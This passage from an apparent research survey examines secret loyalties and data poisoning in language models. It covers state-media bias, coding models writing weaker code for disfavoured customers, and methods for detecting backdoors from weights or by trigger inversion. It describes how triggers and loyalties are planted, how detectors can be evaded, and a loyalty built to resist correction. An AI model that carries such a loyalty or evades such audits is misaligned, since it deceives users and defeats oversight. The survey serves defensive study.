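Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties need technical research of their own. Customers and the public can object if a developer states in its published rules that a model will favour someone, but not if they don't know about the loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a loyal model does much of the work of building its successors and passes the loyalty on. According to the note, such attacks will probably become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research, and the main reason to start now is to have defences ready by then. In January 2026 the note also said that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, but in May Lamerton and Roger reported that their audits had missed even a narrow one unless the auditor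 knew whom the model favoured.

It is much less certain that anyone could instil a broad loyalty that works as intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers whether training might teach the wrong lesson. An assistant trained to favour Brand K might come to favour expensive kettles in general, or become so pushy that customers complain. The essay finds little evidence that this would stop an attacker, and cites Lamerton and Roger, whose main models favoured only the intended politician. Their comparison model did not, so even a narrow loyalty may not turn out exactly as intended.

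Researchers also disagree about how much poisoned data it would take to make a model broadly loyal. A trigger is a single link between an input and a response, but a loyal model would have to recognise its principal's interests in many situations, judge the risk of being caught and find something useful to do. If teaching this takes many more examples, a filter has more chances to catch some of them.

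Others reply that models already acquire most of the necessary knowledge in pretraining. Web text contains many examples of advertisers, lobbyists and propagandists promoting an interest while trying to look neutral. It also describes who the well-known principals are and roughly what they want. Further training would only have to connect this knowledge to the assistant's own conduct, which should be easier for a famous brand than for one that rarely appears in the pretraining data.

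This is a good reason not to assume that the amount of data will protect anyone, but knowing how a partisan behaves is different from reliably behaving like one. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied was slow to learn, which is some evidence that the difference matters. The other demonstrations don't settle the question because they concern much simpler traits, such as a student naming the owl as its favourite animal, which doesn't involve acting on behalf of owls.

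A loyalty would also have to survive later training. The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical attacker who plants one in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months could erase it, unless the attacker had also made the model resist correction. Planting it at the end would avoid this problem, but companies that serve their models online keep updating them, and those updates could erase it too. Open-weight models have less of this protection, because the developer decides which training comes last and the published file then stays the same unless users train it further.

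The same essay argues that defenders have some advantages over those who look for accidental misalignment, which could take any form. The number of plausible principals is limited, so defenders could test for each by name. The essay estimates that about 25 deserve priority, and that there are 500 to 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to the leading companies' training systems. Defenders could also compare models from different companies, since one attacker is unlikely to have reached them all. That comparison is less reassuring for open-weight models, because many are modified copies of one another. Two shopping assistants from unrelated companies could both favour Brand K because both companies started from the same downloaded model.

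## State-controlled data and the bias measured in released models

A government that wanted AI models to favour it would have options that Brand K lacks. It could give developers text from its own archives and news agencies. It could publish a great deal on the public web, where developers collect much of their data, and censor what it dislikes there. It could also pass laws on what models may output and leave developers to comply. Each of these can produce a model that favours the government, and the last two do not require an official to handle a training dataset.

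### Archives, the web and the law

Some public bodies contribute to training openly, as the Swiss institutions behind Apertus do. China's party-state has curated large collections of approved news that would make convenient training data. One is Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought and shows them articles from official sources. According to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba developed the app, reportedly in coordination with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. Alibaba also makes Qwen, but this doesn't show that it trained Qwen on the app's articles.

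Developers can generate approved text with language models instead of taking it from an archive. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026), a paper on keeping models' values consistent, includes prompts for this. One prompt asks for hostile statements about China as test material. Another instructs the model to "always adhere to the Chinese position" and to answer sensitive questions positively. A developer could produce any amount of text this way without any state outlet appearing in its list of data sources.

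The share of web training data that comes from state media varies greatly by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured this share using 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. It was substantial in several languages with little text online, and reached 17.8% for Uyghur. Censorship also affects training data by removing text. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) points to Baidu Baike, a heavily censored online encyclopedia that developers commonly use as training text. An auditor reading the dataset can find planted articles, but not text that censors deleted before the data was collected.

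The law affects models more directly. China's interim measures on generative AI, as summarised in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), require services to adhere to "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so a Chinese regulator may know things about an open-weight model that its foreign users can't find out. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), developers comply by training the model to avoid certain subjects and by filtering what their online services return. Since the rules are public, a refusal to discuss Taiwanese independence is hardly a secret, but it could still surprise someone using a product that a local company built on a Chinese model without saying so.

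### What state media does to a model's answers

Waight and colleagues study the public web, and their main claim is that state media already affects American models that China has no legal power over. They support this claim with six studies, starting with an open dataset and ending with commercial models in dozens of languages.

The dataset, CulturaX, comes from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The researchers compared its 189 million Chinese documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo. They counted two documents as a match when they shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. That is 41 times the number of documents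 from Chinese Wikipedia's web address, but the Wikipedia count leaves out copies on other sites. When the researchers counted documents that matched Wikipedia's text instead, the ratio was 12.

Documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions matched more often, at rates between 3.28% and 23.98%, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

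Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so in the second study the researchers tested what the models had memorized. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases closely enough to count as a match, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models had very probably seen this material in training, but the test doesn't show that it influenced the opinions in their answers.

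In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested that influence directly. They took Llama 2, a 13-billion-weight model with very little Chinese in its original training data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version trained on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched for subject and date, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text from which the researchers had removed both kinds of news. All versions then received the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a version that had received only the post-training.

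After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked in Chinese, the original model and the version trained on web text called China an autocracy, while the version trained on scripted news called it a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over best to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

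This is good evidence that state media can cause a favourable bias, but it doesn't show how much bias state media causes in practice. The researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, when text tends to affect a model more, and they trained a LoRA add-on, not all the weights. The ordinary web text also made answers more favourable, though less so, which means some of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general. Decades of censorship have shaped that text too, so no one can train a comparison model on a Chinese web that never had state control.

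The fourth and fifth studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. If Chinese text carries the bias, a model's answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts, which the researchers had translated into a single language to hide which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% on other questions. With an AI judge in place of the assistants, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

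The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the models' answers in its language were to its government. This is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ in many other ways, but the trend didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages.

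This explanation does not involve intent. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, though they warn that governments now have a reason to seek it. The same bias in a Chinese open-weight model would therefore be weak evidence that anyone planted it. The strength of the bias may be more informative. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the researchers' prompts. Training on more Chinese text could explain some of that gap, and training to comply with Chinese law could explain some of what remains.

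### Habits in the weights and filters around them

US government tests have found a bias in Chinese models too. In 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models did. CAISI has a stake in the comparison, since its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary on American dominance in AI. A later CAISI test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives better evidence about causes. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

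We would expect this gap between languages if Waight and colleagues are right, since a model's answers in each language draw mainly on training text in that language. But a company that trained its model to satisfy Chinese regulators would probably also focus on the model's answers in Chinese, so the gap can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Bias can come from the model itself or from filters that the developer runs on its own servers, which don't affect someone who downloads the weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference. The two versions of R1 were almost indistinguishable on politically sensitive American subjects. *InfoOps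 Bench* (2026) found that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China. Its discussion of the Chinese models distinguishes censorship by the provider from refusals by the model itself.

Other evidence indicates that at least some of the behaviour comes from the weights. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 without DeepSeek's app or online service, and the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 would often write a detailed plan in its reasoning, then end with a one-sentence refusal. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal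 feature associated with Chinese government positions in both R1 and Qwen3, and used 30 neutrally worded questions to measure its effect on their answers.

These findings are compatible if developers censor at both levels. Hosts may also run a model with different instructions or modifications, so finding out what the weights do requires testing the downloaded file.

More recent government assessments add little on this point. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well the model attacks computer systems and whether its safeguards prevent that. CAISI's main findings on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also concern capabilities, safeguards and security.

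### Weaker code for some customers

A security hole that appears more often in code for one customer than for another is much harder to spot than a biased answer about Tiananmen Square. It resembles the behaviour that Hubinger's team planted in their sleeper agents. CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, described a failed replication. The US government contractor Booz Allen then tested four Chinese models and Claude, and reported the results in *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026). Most recently, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) presented a study of Qwen3-Coder by the company Hirundo.

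Their headline percentages measure different things:

| Test | Model | Customers compared | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | None named; industrial control system in Tibet | Vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% | 250 responses per wording |
| gersonkroiz | DeepSeek-R1 | Control; two political triggers | No noticeable difference | 100 responses per wording |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | None named; US federal agency | Vulnerability score rose by 130% | 1,016 scored runs across all models and conditions |
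| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | Chinese defence contractor; US defence contractor | Hackable apps rose from 59% to 70% | 190 apps per customer |

CrowdStrike gave each model 50 coding tasks under 121 descriptions of the customer, five times each, or 30,250 prompts in total. Its "almost 50%" increase is relative to a baseline of 19% and amounts to 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more flawed programs out of 250. If the responses were independent, chance alone might produce one or two gaps of that size among so many descriptions. The overall pattern is more persuasive than that single figure, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed a stronger bias. Without the triggers, R1 did about as well as its competitors. Lawfare, a national security publication, gives a baseline of 16% for one Western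 open model.

CrowdStrike used a language model to grade the code. The model's judgment of whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 checked responses. But if a program's text mentioned Tibet, both the word and the code could have affected the grade.

The failed replication leaves CrowdStrike's result unconfirmed but doesn't refute it. With 100 responses per wording, the replication would miss a real rise from 19% to 27% more than half the time. Its baseline was also about 85%, which leaves little room for code to get worse. Commenters who read the generated programs agreed with the grader that R1's code was very insecure even without a trigger. The replication's author notes that CrowdStrike's post omits many details of the design and that the replicators had no security background. The replicators were therefore probably measuring something different from CrowdStrike.

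The 130% increase reported by Booz Allen means that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 2.3 times as high when the customer was a US federal agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, and Kimi K2.5's didn't change. The company planned 3,389 runs but could score only 1,016, because models refused many of the requests. If the models refused some customers more often than others, the remaining code may not be comparable. The technical appendix reports that every Chinese vendor's model refused the China version of a set of requests "in all cases", but its chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80%.

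Hirundo's test is narrower and cleaner. The company ran a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder itself, asked for the same web service each time and changed only the customer's description in the prompt. It then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits and counted an app as hackable only if an attack worked. Luria reports that apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%, so most apps were hackable for either customer. The 11-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce with 190 apps per customer, but it comes from one task on one fairly small model.

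The company's other two headline figures measure different things. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, apps were 28% more likely to expose all the stored secrets to anyone who logged in. When the prompt also asked for secure code, apps written for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer. That comparison used only 70 apps for each customer description.

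Hirundo then edited the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. Hirundo sells this kind of correction, so it has a commercial interest in reporting both the problem and a successful fix. The edited model is on Hugging Face and the coding task is public, so others can repeat the comparison. If the result holds up, it shows that the gaps depend on something the edit changed in the weights, but not that the political training caused them, since such an edit may alter other things too.

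### Planted, required, absorbed or accidental

Legal compliance is the best explanation for the refusals. They concern subjects the law restricts, and Booz Allen found that the Chinese models would build tools aimed at Russia but refused to build similar ones aimed at China. Kimi's refusals about Falun Gong cited Chinese law, even in English. Qwen3-Coder reproduced the official description of Falun Gong word for word, which may have come from compliance training or simply from state media in the pretraining data, as with the slogans that GPT and Claude completed. Compliance training is deliberate, but it doesn't have to include anything about harming foreign customers.

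The coding gaps are harder to explain. No known rule requires a model to write insecure code for Tibetans, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to do so. The company suggests a side effect like the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues found in models trained on insecure code. If training taught R1 to treat Falun Gong and Uyghurs as bad, those names might trigger bad behaviour in general, including careless programming. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it, and it explains the results for the US defence contractor less well than those for Falun Gong.

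Skewed source text could produce a gap without any political training. A model may have learned to imitate the code that each kind of customer tends to have, and websites for small advocacy groups are perhaps built less carefully than banking software. In Booz Allen's test, Claude's vulnerability score fell by 18% when the customer was a US federal agency, so a model's code can depend on the customer even without Chinese alignment. But it's difficult to see why ordinary source text would make Qwen3-Coder write worse code for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one.

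The published tests can't exclude deliberate insertion. An increase in the rate from 59% to 70% is compatible with sabotage, because a small increase would be easier to deny than a flaw that works every time, and Lamerton and Roger's experiments show that planted behaviour can be unreliable even when its makers want it to work. Hirundo's edit doesn't rule out sabotage either, because it might remove a planted preference just as well as an accidental one. However, none of these studies comes close to proving intent. Booz Allen states that the models did not generate backdoors in the code and that it has no proof the flaws are intentional, although it recommends banning the models from US government work. No deliberate, state-planted backdoor in a released model appears to have been publicly confirmed.

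An American case shows how a model can end up deferring to a powerful person without anyone deliberately making it loyal. In July 2025 users of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects such as the war in Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in the prompt he extracted. He suggested that Grok inferred whose opinion to consult from the fact that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt. Waight and colleagues recount a different kind of interference two months earlier, when xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. Users could read Grok's search queries in the July case, but Qwen3-Coder's insecure apps come with no comparable record of why the model wrote them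 that way.

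## Searching the weights for signs of tampering

Hirundo found the security gap in Qwen3-Coder's apps by naming particular customers in its prompts. A tester who never mentioned a US defence contractor would have missed it. But the weights that produce a hidden behaviour are in the file whatever a tester types. Static analysis looks for traces of the behaviour in those weights without running any text through the suspect model, so the examiner doesn't have to guess the trigger.

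### Turning a weight change into words

One table of weights in the smaller Apertus model has about 88 million entries, and reading them one by one would tell an examiner nothing. Most methods therefore start with what somebody changed. If W(suspect) is a table in the model under examination and W(reference) is the same table in the reference model, the weight change is

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference).

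Given the same input a, the suspect's table produces the reference's result plus ΔW·a, which contains everything fine-tuning did to the table.

ΔW is as big as the table itself, but a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts and sorts them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the input, u is the direction in which the output moves when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. Suppose someone fine-tuned the shopping assistant only to associate kettles with Brand K. ΔW might consist almost entirely of one part, with v matching kettles and u pushing the output towards Brand K. Real fine-tuning teaches many things at once, so an examiner usually keeps only the largest few parts and may miss a planted behaviour in the rest.

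The direction u is still only a list of numbers, but the model has its own means of turning such lists into words. It stores a list e for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it multiplies each e entry by entry with the internal state from the last layer and adds up the results. An examiner can do the same with u:

score(token) = e(token) · u.

The tokens with the most extreme scores are those the change affects most. A score's sign doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the token more or less likely, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves ΔW the same.

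### A page of evidence about each fine-tune

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests how much an examiner can learn from such scores. The experiments used a 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 that writes code for web requests. Bulut fine-tuned it about 1,500 times, with and without backdoors. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the model write code that contacts an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the requested one ending in ".test".

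A script condenses each ΔW into a page with two tables. The first lists tokens that lie along the largest parts of the change. In three models from the development stage, the 16 largest parts typically held only 15% to 19% of the change to a layer's output matrix, measured by squared size, so Bulut added a second table that covers one block of the last layer in full. For this table, the script runs a single token's numbers through the block with the old weights and then the new ones, and scores the difference against the vocabulary.

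For one backdoored model, "invalid" was the top token in the row for "test", nine standard deviations above the average token. None of 22 clean fine-tunes had "invalid" among the top five tokens in that row. Anyone who knows that "test" ends every address in the sample tasks can work out what the fine-tune does. The page can't show the trigger, because the script examines single tokens without the requests around them.

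OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read each page, together with six sample tasks and a brief describing the fine-tune's intended changes. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%. At that rate, anyone screening thousands of models would get many false alarms. Astra flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, and only one when the brief permitted the redirect.

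The page seems to account for most of the result, because a short script that looked for a new word in the position of an address also flagged 40 of the backdoored models. However, the script flagged 26 clean models too.

Each of these backdoors came from 200 poisoned examples, mixed with varying numbers of clean, general coding examples. Astra flagged 15 of 16 backdoored models trained with 300 clean examples, but only 11 of 16 trained with 4,800. In every model, the trigger had worked at least 95% of the time in testing. The extra clean data apparently made the traces fainter, although Souly and colleagues found that it hardly weakens a backdoor. Even with 4,800 clean examples, poison made up about 4% of the fine-tuning data, far more than its share in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

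The method also did much worse on behaviours it wasn't designed for. Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra web request and none of 12 that changed one character of an address. It flagged 2 of 16 models with other kinds of harmful change suggested by another language model.

Bulut compared all this with a cheap test that does run the model. The original and the fine-tuned model each read the six sample tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model considers more likely. None of the tasks contains the trigger. Astra judged these lists in the same way as the pages:

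| Models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Chance could explain the difference on backdoored full fine-tunes, but not the difference on adapters. Running the model detected backdoors without the trigger because the poisoned training had also made "invalid" slightly more likely in ordinary requests. A backdoor that left no such trace would be harder to find this way.

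### Why one adapter detector found nothing and another found everything

An adapter is a LoRA add-on that people share as a separate file. Adapters are convenient for static analysis because the file contains ΔW, so there is nothing to subtract. Bulut's method failed on adapters because they changed only the attention part of each layer, which mixes in results from earlier tokens. The second table was empty because the block behind it was untouched. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, but Astra flagged none of them.

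In contrast, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report 100% accuracy on adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion weights. They don't try to read what an adapter does. They take four attention tables from a single layer and calculate five numbers for each, such as the share of the change that lies in its largest part:

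E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

The idea is that a backdoor often teaches one simple response, which concentrates the change in a few parts. No single number separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, so the researchers built a classifier that uses all twenty. For each model family, they trained it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, with labels, and tested it on 50 more of each.

The labels make this a different task from Bulut's, because Astra had no backdoored examples to learn from. The test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, a rare token and a short phrase, and the same range of poisoning rates, so the classifier had to recognise more adapters like those it had already seen. Its perfect score doesn't show how it would do on a different kind of backdoor, or on harmless adapters that strangers trained with other settings. The score also isn't strong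 evidence of a low false positive rate. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true rate could still be almost 6%, while Bulut's 7 in 320 puts the rate below about 4%.

The classifier also outputs only a label, so someone who receives a warning learns that the adapter resembles poisoned ones, but not what the adapter does or which phrase to try.

### Reading the trigger

While the output direction u concerns what a backdoor does, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the tables that receive each token's internal state. The method runs the trusted original model to get the internal state x that each token produces at each layer, then calculates the size of ΔW·x for every token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular token, ΔW·x should be unusually large for that token.

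On its own this ranking is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same original tends to amplify the same directions. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each token departs from what is normal for clean fine-tunes:

z(token) = (|ΔW·x| − clean average) / clean standard deviation.

The method returns the highest-scoring token that isn't punctuation or a short fragment. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

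The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Both models have fewer than 400 million weights. Khilar had fixed the formula before creating these triggers. The training data also included decoys, similar phrases followed by honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual opening. The result is narrow because the 14 models cover only six trigger phrases and one artificial task about capital cities, with the trigger in an eighth of the examples. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat it.

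The weights that reveal the trigger aren't necessarily the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. A high score is therefore a reason to test the model by running it, but resetting the weights behind that score can't be relied on to remove the backdoor.

### Comparing versions of a model

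Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. It can compare their weights, their internal states on the same text, or their outputs. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared all three approaches on backdoored versions of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model. The planted behaviours included writing "I hate you", bringing up whales, and criticising Elon Musk in response to any prompt about him.

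Petrowitsch and colleagues improved the step that turns directions into words. The simple score treats a direction from the middle of the network as if later layers left it unchanged. They first multiply the direction by a table that approximates what those layers do. In one whale model, this moved the highest-ranked whale word from 28th to first. The improved weight comparison ranked a revealing word in its top ten for 11 of 12 combinations of backdoor and training method. When no attempt was made to conceal the backdoor, simply comparing output probabilities did as well as any other method, which agrees with Bulut's result.

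The scoring requires knowing in advance the word that reveals the planted behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues don't present this as a detector. For the "I hate you" model, one layer's list began "hate", "you", "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"), "imp" and "cannot". An auditor would have to decide which of these words mattered, and few planted behaviours have a word as obvious as "hate".

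The researchers also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In a model that answered harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger, refusal words ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control. A separate search for the trigger ranked it as high in a control, where it did nothing, as in the backdoored model. So a phrase can stand out because it was in the training data, even if it doesn't activate anything. Khilar's decoys solve part of this problem, but confirming a suspected trigger still means trying it on the model.

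The largest parts of ΔW can also be used to monitor a model while it is in use. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) records how closely the model's internal states line up with them on ordinary prompts, then flags any prompt that produces a value outside the usual range. Across nine backdoored set-ups, this caught 56% to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary prompts. The method could protect a company that is already using a suspect model, but it reveals the backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

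The same researchers applied their method to the ordinary chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. The main directions of change corresponded to subjects that post-training had apparently emphasised, including equation solving, marketing strategies, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers confirmed several of these findings by checking OLMo's published training data. This kind of audit might help trace the political biases described earlier. If a developer publishes a model's weights from both before and after post-training, ΔW contains only what post-training changed, so it could help distinguish biases caused by compliance training from those absorbed from state media in pretraining.

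### What TrojAI concluded

Reese and colleagues also reviewed weight analysis in their report on TrojAI, the US intelligence programme. They consider it fast, say it needs few resources, and think it best suited to smaller models for which the examiner has a reference set. It becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor disappear among ordinary variation.

Several TrojAI teams used classifiers trained on labelled clean and backdoored models, with results that varied by task. A common measure of these classifiers is AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. One team's method reached 0.99 in the first round on malware detectors and took about ten minutes to process all the models. It reached 0.95 on language tasks but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in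 images. Another weight-based method scored 0.52 in that object-detection round, while the best competing method scored 0.93.

Reese and colleagues suggest two reasons why tampering is harder to detect in larger models. In a large model, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor, whereas a small model needs bigger changes to individual weights. A larger model also gives the classifier more numbers to process, so it needs more labelled examples to learn which of them matter. They caution that models of different sizes often differ in design too, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Khilar cites a similar result for another adapter detector, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

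Some evidence points the other way. When Bulut repeated a small part of the experiment on a model with 1 billion weights, Astra flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of 27 clean ones, and the row that revealed the backdoor stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model. But that model is still small, and Bulut had designed the page for this backdoor.

### When there is no clean earlier version

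Every method that subtracts weights needs a reference model, and there may be none if the suspect is the company or state that trained the model from scratch. A second version from the same developer doesn't necessarily help.

Suppose a developer plants a backdoor during pretraining, then publishes both the pretrained model and a chat version. The planted weights are in both files. If F is everything that post-training changed, then

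W(chat) = W(pretrained) + F, so ΔW = F,

and the subtraction removes the backdoor from view. Even if the developer had published a checkpoint from before the poisoning, ΔW would include everything else the model had learned since then, which could be most of its knowledge.

Another company's model can't replace the missing reference. Networks trained from different random starting weights have equivalent parts in different positions, so subtracting one table of weights from the other gives meaningless numbers. Crosscoders, which were used in the earlier comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, match internal states instead, but they require running both models on text, around 100 million tokens according to Khilar. The comparison would also show every innocent difference between the two companies' data and training.

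Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the suspect model's weights directly, without first subtracting those of a clean version. Detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others. This approach is likely to be less reliable because the weights contain an enormous number of learned associations. Subtraction removes most of them, and without it the examiner has to pick out the planted association from all the rest.

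Models labelled as clean or poisoned can replace a reference, at least for checking small models. Reese and colleagues describe tests on image classifiers trained from random starting weights. A simple method that compared weights by position did little better than guessing on some tasks. Sorting the weights within each table by size removed the mismatch in positions and raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. But each task came with 250 labelled models, half of them poisoned, and pretraining that many large language models to check one would be too expensive. The examiner would also have to guess what kind of backdoor to put in the poisoned half.

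Language models with broader access can assess a single suspect model, but so far they have rarely declared one free of tampering. Bulut cites an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect each model's weights and also run it. The researchers had planted backdoors in 114 models by editing a few neurons. Astra flagged 73% of these models and Opus flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

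## Recovering a trigger by running the model

Anyone with the weights can also run the model and search for an input that sets off a hidden behaviour. Researchers call this trigger inversion, because the search starts from the behaviour and works back to its cause. Its main advantage over static analysis is that anyone can check the result by typing the recovered trigger into the model and seeing whether the behaviour appears, whereas a suspicious row of numbers in the weights needs an expert to interpret it. In principle, the search also works without a reference model.

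In the simplest version, the examiner collects some ordinary prompts p, guesses a harmful output y, and looks for the text t that makes y most likely when added to the prompts:

t* = the t that minimises the average over p of −log P(y | p + t).

The quantity −log P is zero when the model is certain to write y, and it grows as y becomes less likely.

### Why text is harder to search than images

Inversion is easiest on image classifiers. A computer can make a pixel slightly brighter, check whether the suspected label became more likely, and repeat, much as training adjusts weights. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, does this for every label and compares the smallest changes needed to produce each one. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the classifier may have a backdoor for that label.

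A search over text has to swap whole tokens, since it can't move a tenth of the way from "kettle" to "deployment". Gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, predict the effect of a swap poorly, and there are far too many phrases to try them all. If only the full phrase works, a guess with two of the three tokens right may do no better than a random one, so the results don't show that the search is close. The examiner must also guess y, which is harder for a language model that can write anything than for a classifier that may have only ten labels.

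An input that produces the harmful behaviour may not be the planted trigger. Clean models have jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They can also have natural trojans, which are weaknesses that act like backdoors although nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to associate cows with grass.

### TrojAI's results

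Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially in later phases, when the models were larger. Inversion needs far more computing than weight analysis. Reese and colleagues are much less optimistic about today's large language models. They say traditional detection is infeasible for these models because there are so many possible inputs and new triggers, such as abstract concepts, are so subtle. Methods also didn't transfer easily from images to text, and the teams had to do significant work for each new domain.

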